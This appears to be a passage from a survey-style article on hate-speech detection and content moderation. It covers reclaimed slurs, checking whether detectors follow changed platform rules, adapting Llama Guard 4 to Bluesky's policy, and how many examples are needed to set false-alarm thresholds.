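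Reclaimed slurs are harder because the label can depend on who is writing. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) analysed how annotators judged the same tweets when the author did or did not belong to the group the slur targets. Membership often influenced whether annotators considered a tweet hate speech, but how much it mattered varied by slur, and they applied no single rule.

A detector that receives only the tweet can't take this into account unless the text hints at the author's identity. Access to activations doesn't help, since the model computes them from the same text. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) states formally that once the input is known, the activations add no information about the label.

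To get around the problem, *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) prompts a language model to assume that the author belongs to the community that has reclaimed the slur. That may reduce false alarms within the community, but on an open platform it could also make the model miss cases where outsiders use the word as an insult. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the training data, because a detector that has learned mostly from outsiders' use of a slur may treat every use as hateful.

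### Platform rules and new thresholds

The crossed design would also work for testing whether a detector applies a platform's rules. One forum might allow swearing but ban slurs even in quotations, while another allows quoted slurs but bans swearing. The first forum would ban a post that quotes a slur and allow one that says "what a bloody brilliant match", and the second would do the reverse. A detector that ignores the rules would give each post the same verdict on both forums, so it would be wrong about each post on one of them.

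For a platform with a stable policy, this may not matter much, because the detector can learn the policy from labelled examples. If the policy changes or one detector serves several communities, the platform has to collect new labels or use a model that can apply a written rule. In the crossed test, models did this well only when they reasoned step by step. Such reasoning is slow, so a platform could use it only for the texts that a faster detector selects, as Anthropic and Google do with their text classifiers.

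Developers can give a guard new rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) replaces the built-in categories of Llama Guard 4 with the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. The crossed test shows why a developer should not only check the guard's accuracy under the new policy but also reverse a rule and see whether the verdicts change. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) ran a similar test on images and found that models often recognised risky content but didn't follow a changed policy. Training on pairs close to the boundary between allowed and prohibited images improved the results, much as training on matched requests did for Schwarz.

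Each new policy or type of text also needs its own threshold, and a handful of examples isn't enough to set one. Suppose a platform wants to be 95% sure that it flags at most 5% of harmless comments. The strictest simple choice is to set the threshold at the highest score among *n* harmless examples. This fails if all *n* scores fall in the lower 95% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.95ⁿ. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* calculates that the platform needs at least 59 examples, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. For a limit of 1% false positives, it needs at least 299.
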